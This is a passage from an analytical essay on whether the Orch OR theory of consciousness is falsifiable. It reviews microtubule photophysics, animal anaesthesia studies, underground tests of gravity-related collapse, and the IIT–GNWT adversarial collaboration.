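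A group at the University of Central Florida studied a slower signal, the faint glow that microtubules give off after a light shining on them is switched off. At a conference in 2022, the researchers reported that anaesthetics shortened this glow and a non-anaesthetic control drug did not. A full account would be valuable because the Princeton result looks weakest on this comparison. But the finding became known through the talk and press coverage, not a journal article, and *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) omits it from its review of the evidence. Delayed light can also come from energy trapped in long-lived molecular states, which again need not involve a long-lived superposition.

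In superradiance, many molecules share one excitation and release it as light faster than any of them could alone. Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, looked for signs of it in microtubules. They measured the quantum yield, the share of absorbed light that a material re-emits. Faster emission should raise the yield, because it leaves less time for the energy to escape as heat.

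Free tryptophan had a yield of 12.4%. The raw yield was 6.8% for tubulin pairs and between 10.3% and 12.0% for microtubules, depending on how the researchers corrected for scattered light. Tryptophan accounts for only about half the light that tubulin absorbs, so they adjusted for the rest and obtained 10.6% for the pairs and 15.7% to 19.5% for microtubules. Microtubules had a higher yield than tubulin pairs with or without the adjustment, but they had a higher yield than free tryptophan only with it.

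This is good evidence that assembly changes how tubulin handles light, and superradiance is a plausible reason, but not the only one. Babcock and colleagues note that tryptophan's yield in different proteins ranges from about a tenth of its value in water to nearly three times that value. Assembly could therefore brighten tryptophan by blocking some of the ways it loses energy without emitting light. Their model assumes that those losses stay the same as the network grows.

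The more dramatic figures, for networks of over 100,000 tryptophans, come from the model. A superradiant state is also a poor candidate for a long-lived superposition, because it is bright only while it rapidly emits its energy. The brightest states in the model last hundreds of femtoseconds. The model also predicts dark states that last tens of seconds, but the yield measurements did not detect them individually.

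*Quantum Models of Consciousness* raises a further problem with such calculations. A model can assign an excitation a probability of being at each of two sites even when it is at only one of them and nobody knows which. Showing that it is in a superposition of both requires a measure of coherence between the sites. Babcock and colleagues did not test anaesthetics, and a null result would not have counted against Orch OR, because the theory makes no prediction about how much ultraviolet light microtubules re-emit.

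### Rats and mice on microtubule drugs

Animal experiments bear more directly on consciousness, but so far none has included a quantum measurement. Orch OR's defenders expect drugs that stabilise microtubules to make anaesthetics less effective. Khan and colleagues injected eight male rats with epothilone B, a stabiliser that reaches the brain. They then gave the rats 4% isoflurane to breathe and timed how long they took to lose the ability to turn over when placed on their backs. Losing this ability is the usual stand-in for unconsciousness in rodents. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

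After treatment the rats took 69 seconds longer on average (95% confidence interval: 37 to 109 seconds), and seven of the eight were slower than before. When the researchers left out eight outlying sessions, the effect remained statistically significant, but the interval dropped to 13 to 43 seconds.

The main weakness is that each rat had all its control sessions before it received the drug, so the delay could reflect growing tolerance to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues calculated that tolerance might add 2.5 seconds a day, or 40 seconds over 16 days, too little to explain the result. But four rats that never received the drug also became slower, by the same 69 seconds, over about 70 days of repeated sessions. After a break of 41 days, their times rose by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as in the treated rats after their injections. Over 16 days that would add 72 seconds, enough to account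 for the whole effect.

Other estimates from the same experiment showed no tolerance, or even growing sensitivity, so this does not prove that the drug had no effect. A parallel group of rats given only dummy injections on the same schedule would have made the result much easier to interpret.

Supporters have treated a later mouse experiment as a replication of the rat findings. *Conscious active inference II*, another 2025 paper from Wiest's laboratory, says the experiment "dramatically confirmed" a functional interaction between microtubule drugs and isoflurane. Ma and Wang write that it broadly replicated the rat findings. The mouse data do show an interaction, but for the drug most closely related to the one used in rats, the effect was the opposite of that seen in rats.

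Li, You and colleagues (2025), in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, gave male mice microtubule drugs or morphine for more than two weeks, then raised the isoflurane concentration in steps. Epothilone D, a microtubule stabiliser, made the mice more sensitive to isoflurane. Half of them lost the righting reflex at 0.75%, compared with 0.97% for mice given saline. Paclitaxel, another stabiliser, had a small effect in the predicted direction, raising the figure from 0.98% to 1.05%. Neither drug significantly changed how quickly mice were anaesthetised at a fixed concentration, the measure that had changed in the rats.

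Li and colleagues found the greatest resistance with morphine, at 1.16% compared with 0.97%. Opioids can affect microtubules, but morphine also acts on opioid receptors throughout the nervous system, so the result is weak evidence for a microtubule mechanism.

Because the species, doses and schedules differed, the mouse result does not refute the rat result, but it does show that knowing a drug stabilises microtubules is not enough to predict its effect on anaesthesia. If Orch OR firmly predicted resistance, the epothilone D result would count as a failed prediction. Its defenders can avoid that conclusion because the theory does not specify how stabilising a microtubule should affect its quantum states.

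In the Princeton experiment, the microtubules already contained an excess of paclitaxel, a stabiliser, and the anaesthetics still shortened the distance the energy travelled. If stabilisers work by shielding quantum effects, paclitaxel should have weakened the anaesthetics' influence, but the experiment could not test this because it included no comparison without paclitaxel.

Evidence from patients is also mixed. Khan and colleagues cite a study of breast cancer surgery in which patients who had received taxanes, the drug family that includes paclitaxel, needed more opioid pain relief than other patients and had a stronger blood-pressure response to the first cut. But their heart rates and the amount of anaesthetic they received did not differ significantly. Taxanes also enter the brain poorly.

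Even a clean result in animals would allow a classical explanation. Microtubules are the tracks along which neurons carry proteins and chemical messengers to their synapses, so a drug that disturbs them could change how neurons communicate. Khan and colleagues accept that classical theories might accommodate their findings, but argue that isoflurane seems to disrupt synapses through other proteins and through mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. They add that Orch OR predicted a role for microtubules, while rival theories made no prediction about them.

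That is some support for the theory, but researchers had proposed microtubules as a target of anaesthetics by 1968, decades before Orch OR. Their proposal doesn't depend on any claim about quantum collapse.

### Wiest's case and its critics

Wiest's 2025 paper combines these findings. Anaesthetics seem to share a target, microtubules are the best remaining candidate, and experiments have found quantum effects in them at room temperature. He proposes that consciousness depends on a delicate quantum state shared by many microtubules. Even weak binding by an anaesthetic would disrupt this state, while other proteins, whose quantum activity is already disordered, would function as before. This would explain how drugs that bind all over the brain can remove consciousness but leave much other brain activity intact.

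Wiest also points out that the same gases slow or stop movement in plants and single-celled organisms. He sees this as a sign that consciousness developed from older processes in microtubules. It could equally mean that the gases interfere with basic cell functions and that loss of consciousness is one of many results.

Wiest's evidence from living people comes from magnetic resonance imaging. Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez reported signals timed to the heartbeat, which they interpreted as a sign of entanglement in the brain. The signals weakened in sleep and correlated with short-term memory. A critic argued that pulsing blood and brain tissue could produce similar signals, and Ma and Wang found no independent replication. The scans detect hydrogen nuclei in water, so even if the interpretation is correct, they do not show that microtubules are involved.

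The most puzzling evidence Wiest cites is that xenon isotopes with nuclear spin were weaker anaesthetics in mice than isotopes without it, although they are chemically almost identical. Ma and Wang note that the difference might come from a quantum effect in ordinary chemical reactions, in which spin influences how pairs of molecules react. If so, nuclear spin could affect anaesthesia without the kind of superposition Orch OR requires.

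The 2026 reviews accept that the subject is now testable but do not think the tests have established much. Ma and Wang, philosophers at Xiamen University, credit Orch OR with concrete experiments and some promising early results. They also identify the largest gap in the evidence for Hameroff's second prediction, which is that the expected match between a drug's potency and its effect on microtubules' quantum behaviour has appeared only in computer modelling. The Princeton group tested two anaesthetics, each at one concentration, too few to show such a match.

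Arias-Carrión, Ortega-Robles and Manjarrez (2026) are more severe in *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, concluding that no study has demonstrated entanglement, long-lived coherence or collapse in neural tissue by the standards physicists apply to controlled quantum systems. Sergi and colleagues, who want to develop Orch OR, also concede that nobody has proved the entanglement between neurons that the theory relies on. *What is quantum biology?* (2026) describes evidence that superpositions can affect chemical reactions, but only under special conditions, including extremely short timescales. Orch OR needs superpositions to last much longer.

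### Experiments that could decide more

Ma and Wang want laboratories to register their plans in advance and compare several anaesthetics at several doses. The dampening should increase with the dose and with the drug's potency. They also want researchers to record signals from microtubules alongside brain activity and behaviour, to see whether the signals change when an animal loses consciousness.

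Echternach, an independent researcher, proposes six experiments and states what would count as failure in each. One would repeat Babcock and colleagues' measurements with isoflurane, propofol and xenon, and finding no change at clinical doses would count against the quantum account. Because of the picrotoxin result, this experiment also needs drugs that are not anaesthetics, which his outline does not include. Other experiments would replace particular tryptophans, or change the water around the microtubules, to find out what the extra brightness depends on.

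Echternach's most important proposal is to measure decoherence directly. The method, two-dimensional electronic spectroscopy, uses sequences of extremely short laser pulses to track how coherence between excited states fades. He would count the result as a failure if the researchers detected no coherence, or none lasting longer than 10⁻¹³ seconds. In his October 2026 paper, he described this measurement as still to be done.

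A result that met that standard might still refute Orch OR. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a collapse after 25 milliseconds requires 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, and their figures imply about 10²⁰ in the whole brain. If gravitational energy is proportional to the number of tubulins, even a superposition of all of them would take about five picoseconds to collapse. Coherence that lasted one picosecond would therefore end before collapse, even though it would last ten times longer than Tegmark estimated.

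But if the energy grows with the square of the mass instead, the minimum time is far shorter and the measurement could no longer rule out the theory in this way. Hameroff and Penrose would need to settle which rule applies before anyone takes the measurement.

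## Whether Orch OR has proved easier to refute than its rivals

"Easily falsifiable" can mean that a theory is easy to test, because laboratories can check its predictions quickly and cheaply, or that its core is at risk, because a failed prediction would force its supporters to give up its central claims. A theory can have one property without the other. For example, next week's horoscope is easy to test, but astrologers do not abandon astrology when the horoscope is wrong.

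Parts of Orch OR are easy to test. According to Hameroff, a two-year, $230,000 grant funded the Princeton and Florida experiments. The main contest between IIT and GNWT, the neural version of GWT, took five years and 256 volunteers. Whether tests can refute Orch OR's core depends on how Hameroff and Penrose have responded when its predictions were challenged.

### The predictions of 1998

Hameroff (1998) ended a paper on quantum computation in microtubules with twenty testable predictions. In their 2014 review, Hameroff and Penrose commented on each one. They saw some support for six, thought the evidence on seven unclear, described three as moot and listed four as untested. They recorded no failures and wrote that the theory's expectations "have fared rather well so far".

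Some of this scoring is generous. One prediction concerned how tubulins, which have two slightly different halves, line up in the microtubule wall. In an "A-lattice" each half sits beside the opposite kind in the next column, and in a "B-lattice" it mostly sits beside its own kind. Hameroff predicted that the dendrites of cortical neurons contain largely A-lattice microtubules, which suit the theory's quantum computing better. Studies of mouse brains found mostly B-lattices. Hameroff and Penrose answered that these microtubules include stretches of A-lattice, that the theory may need only a few such stretches for short periods, and that B-lattices might also work, though less well. They marked the prediction as unclear, but it is hard to think of a finding about lattices that would contradict this weaker version.

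Three more predictions concerned actin, a protein that can form a gel around microtubules. In 1998 Hameroff wrote that quantum coherence "requires" isolation by this gel. By 2014 he and Penrose considered the matter moot, because Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan had reported signs of coherence in warm microtubules without the gel. If the group was right, the 1998 requirement was wrong, but the finding would still favor the theory. Of the six predictions with some support, three rely on the same group's electrical measurements, which have not been replicated.

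Several of the remaining predictions could turn out true or false without much effect on Orch OR. One was that gap junctions link neurons that fire in synchrony, which a neuroscientist can accept without accepting any claim about quantum states. The prediction closest to the theory's core was number eighteen, that an isolated superposition in a laboratory will collapse by itself after the time given by Penrose's formula. By 1998 Penrose had begun discussing such an experiment with the physicist Anton Zeilinger, but in 2014 firm results still seemed several years away.

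### Changing the quantum bit

In the early papers, each tubulin flips between two shapes, and a superposition of both shapes serves as the qubit. In 2009 Laura McKemmish, Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues argued that this could not work in a cell. Changing the protein's shape would take chemical fuel, and synchronizing the changes across a microtubule would use too much energy and give off too much heat. They also objected to the electrical switch proposed to drive the change. The electrons in a single ring of atoms spread evenly around it, so the ring does not have two states to switch between.

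Hameroff and Penrose accepted both points but denied that either damaged the theory. They replied that the switch had always needed at least two rings, that their calculations had used dipoles all along, and that nuclei need to move only femtometres. They called the early descriptions of large shape changes "admittedly, though unintentionally, misleading". The change began before the 2009 criticism. The newer qubit, a spiral path of dipoles through many tubulins, dates from 2002, according to *On the quantum theory of consciousness*, a hostile 2015 blog post from Mapping Ignorance.

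The post nevertheless accuses Penrose and Hameroff of changing the theory to escape the evidence. It cites *The Revised Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness*, in which Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues (2013) wanted a precise description of the qubit's quantum states, how they become entangled and how they stay coherent for long enough. Hameroff replied in the comments, at length and with some swearing. He pointed out that the author had criticised the theory for changing but then asked for a new and mature version of it.

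He has a point, since scientists are supposed to revise theories that run into trouble. But a revision is better judged by whether it gives experimenters something new to refute. The move to dipoles did, because it led to the simulations that ranked anaesthetics by their effect on tubulin's vibrations. The change in the required coherence time is harder to defend. Hameroff conceded in the same comments that the theory used to require 25 milliseconds, and said it now required only 10⁻⁷ seconds. He then described the theory as in excellent agreement with Bandyopadhyay's figure of 10⁻⁴ seconds. That figure is 250 times shorter than the old requirement, and it met the new one because the requirement had dropped by a factor of 250,000.

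Hameroff and Penrose answered at least one objection without changing their theory. In the 1990s the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland objected that patients take colchicine, a gout drug that disrupts microtubules, without losing consciousness. But colchicine does not pass from the blood into the brain, and Hameroff and Penrose cite animal experiments in which injecting it directly into the brain caused severe cognitive impairment and apparent unconsciousness. However, disrupted transport inside neurons could again explain the animal results.

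### Radiation from collapsing matter

Penrose's formula gives the lifetime of a superposition but does not describe the collapse itself. Diósi, who reached the same formula independently, added equations for the collapse. In his version, collapse jostles all matter slightly and at random, even matter that is not in a superposition. Charged particles emit radiation when jostled, so physicists can test Diósi's equations by looking for that radiation.

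The amount of radiation depends on a length called R₀, the distance over which the theory smears out each particle's mass. The theory needs some smearing because a point mass would have infinite gravitational self-energy and collapse instantly. A smaller R₀ makes collapse faster and the radiation stronger, in proportion to 1/R₀³. Diósi came to treat R₀ as an unknown that experiments could limit. Penrose's approach ties it to the spread of a nucleus's position, which physicists can calculate for a given material. In cold germanium, that spread is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres.

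*Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with a germanium detector eight centimetres across. The detector was shielded with lead and copper and placed under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where the rock blocks most cosmic rays. In about 62 days it recorded 576 events in the relevant energy range, while the team expected 506 from known radioactivity. The team's formula for the number of events expected from collapse is 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹/R₀³, with R₀ in metres. If R₀ is the nuclear spread, as Penrose proposed, the formula gives about 144,000 events, so the experiment excluded Diósi's equations with that value of R₀ by a wide margin. The data put R₀ above 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres with 95% probability.

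Later detectors have raised the limit. In *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025) used a dark-matter detector filled with liquid xenon to set what is now the strongest limit of this kind, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi, Catalina Curceanu and two colleagues applied the Gran Sasso limit to Orch OR. The limit, R₀, is about 20,000 times the nuclear radius, a, that Hameroff and Penrose had used, so moving a nucleus by about its own radius hardly changes the smeared-out mass. The self-energy for one nucleus drops from their Gm²/a to roughly Gm²d²/R₀³, where d is the distance moved. When d is close to a, the self-energy is about 10¹³ times smaller, and the theory needs about 10¹³ times more tubulins to compensate.

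McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, gives the team's result: a collapse after 25 milliseconds would require 4 × 10²³ tubulins, up from 2 × 10¹⁰. A whole brain has about 10²⁰. Allowing half a second for the collapse would reduce the requirement twentyfold, but it would still be 200 times the number in a brain.

The team also considered a larger movement, in which whole tubulins would be in two places about three nanometres apart. According to Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022), 10¹² tubulins would then be enough, or about a million neurons' worth if one tubulin in a thousand took part. The team thought this implausible too, because no laboratory has kept nearly that much matter coherent for 25 milliseconds.

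Hameroff and Penrose have another reason to avoid this option, because their answer to Tegmark's decoherence estimate relied on separations of femtometres. Moving whole proteins by nanometres would bring back much of the decoherence problem they said they had escaped. The version based on beats is less vulnerable to decoherence because it needs coherence for only 10⁻⁸ seconds, but a collapse that fast takes 2.5 million times as much energy as one after 25 milliseconds. Under Diósi's equations, this makes the shortage of tubulins worse. If energy is proportional to the number of tubulins, even the three-nanometre option would need 2.5 × 10¹⁸ of them, or one in every forty in the brain.

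### Which version the experiments refuted

Penrose does not accept Diósi's equations. McQueen agrees that the measurements refute one variant of Orch OR, but says that nobody had advocated that variant and that it contradicts what Hameroff and Penrose believe. Collapse is gradual in Diósi's model but instantaneous in Penrose's. In a 2022 book chapter, Penrose deals with the radiation through an idea McQueen calls retroactivity. On this view, when a spread-out particle collapses, it becomes true that the particle was fairly well localised all along. It therefore gets no kick from being suddenly squeezed into one place, and there is no large burst of radiation.

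McQueen finds this interesting but notes that it lacks exact mathematics, which the 2022 team saw as a weakness of Orch OR. McQueen replies that Penrose could respond that the models with exact equations are the ones that predict unwanted radiation and conflict with relativity. A physicist can reasonably wait for better concepts, but until then experimenters have no predicted signal to look for.

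The Gran Sasso physicists now describe the limits of their result in much the same way. In *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026), Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, including Diósi, write that Penrose's lifetime formula by itself "was not tested at all". They add that Diósi's own model survives if R₀ is above the xenon limit, and that a different pattern of random jostling could produce fewer energetic photons. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025), by other theorists, proposes a collapse without random noise, so the radiation limits do not apply to it. Curceanu and colleagues insist that anyone who proposes such an alternative must work out its numbers and compare them with other experiments.

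McQueen's defence weakens Hameroff's claim. He writes that if Penrose's approach fails, Orch OR will have to fall back on another variant, perhaps one built on a different collapse model in which gravity plays some part. No single experiment can refute Orch OR if its core is only that collapse has something to do with gravity, but one could if the core includes Penrose's formula. Penrose and three colleagues proposed putting a mirror with a mass of about 10⁻¹² kilograms into a superposition of two places. By the formula, the superposition should collapse within 2 to 13 milliseconds. If it reliably lasted much longer, that would refute the formula, which sets the timing of every conscious moment in Orch OR.

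That is the eighteenth prediction from 1998, and physicists still cannot test it. Donadi and colleagues gave a mass of around 10⁻²³ kilograms for the heaviest molecules used in comparable experiments, a hundred billion times less than the mirror's. In 2026 Curceanu and colleagues wrote that a direct test still needed better laboratory techniques.

### The contest between IIT and GNWT

The rivals have been tested more formally. Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported a collaboration between supporters of both theories and researchers committed to neither. They agreed on the design, the conflicting predictions and how to interpret each outcome, and registered these in advance. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible images for varying lengths of time while the researchers recorded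 their brain activity using magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors around the head or, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull.

IIT's supporters predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the image, but the researchers did not find this. GNWT's supporters expected "ignition", a sudden burst of broadcasting, when the image appeared and again when it vanished, but the second burst was mostly missing. The prefrontal cortex, which GNWT treats as central to the workspace, also carried little information about some features of the images. However, activity at the back of the brain did track how long the image lasted, as IIT predicted, and frontal areas did synchronise with early visual areas, as GNWT predicted.

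IIT's failed prediction was only indirectly tied to the theory's core. To derive a prediction about synchrony from phi, IIT's supporters had to assume that phi peaks at the back of the cortex and that synchrony between recording sites would reveal the connections that matter. The experiment did not measure phi, which nobody can compute for a whole human brain. The electrodes may also have missed the relevant areas.

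GNWT's failed prediction came closer to refuting it, because the theory identifies consciousness with broadcasting. When an image disappears, the viewer's experience changes, so the new content should ignite the workspace. A defender could reply that people barely noticed the moment of disappearance because their task did not depend on it. But that reply implies that ignition will appear when people attend to the disappearance, which laboratories can test with existing equipment.

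Neither camp gave up its theory. When the consortium presented its first results in 2023, Melanie Boly, a supporter of IIT, took them as support for the claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reported that the contest had produced no winner.

The publicity did set off a dispute over IIT. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, a 2025 commentary in *Nature Neuroscience* with many signatories, argues that IIT is unscientific because its core claims cannot be tested even in principle. Michael Herzog, one of the checklist's three authors, signed it. Giulio Tononi, who created IIT, and colleagues replied in the same journal that the charge reflected a clash between two approaches, one that explains consciousness through computation and function and one that starts from experience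 itself. Their reply explains why the two sides disagree about what counts as evidence, but it would not persuade anyone who wants an observation that could refute IIT's core claims. Two other signatories, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, widened the question beyond IIT in the title of an October 2026 article in *Neuron*, "Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?"

### How far a failure reaches

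Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel argued in *Falsification and consciousness* (2021) that theories of consciousness face a dilemma. If a theory's predictions can change while a person's reports stay the same, it faces the problem that the replaced brain raises for IIT and Orch OR. If a theory defines consciousness by what people report or do, its predictions depend strictly on the reports, so the two can never conflict and the theory can't be refuted.

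Hameroff's microtubule test avoids this dilemma because it checks a physical condition and involves no reports or experiences. IIT and GNWT also have physical requirements, but these are unlikely to refute either theory. IIT needs feedback in the brain and GNWT needs long-range connections, and anatomists found both long ago. Orch OR needs coherence in warm microtubules, which many physicists consider impossible. If a laboratory showed that no such coherence exists on any timescale the theory can use, that result would refute Orch OR as a theory of microtubules.

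Orch OR's proponents have changed its timescale, qubit and preferred lattice, and they have not said which further changes would mean abandoning the theory. New Scientist (2024) describes Hameroff's idea as "a series of independent proposals" that he presents as a single package, so one proposal can be refuted without refuting the others.

A failed prediction could count more heavily against Orch OR than against IIT, because Orch OR depends on disputed physics that experiments can test without measuring experience. Orch OR compares less favourably with GNWT, because researchers have already tested GNWT's central mechanism with existing equipment and failed to find the second burst it predicted. An equally direct test of Penrose's formula would need a mirror in superposition, which nobody can yet make.
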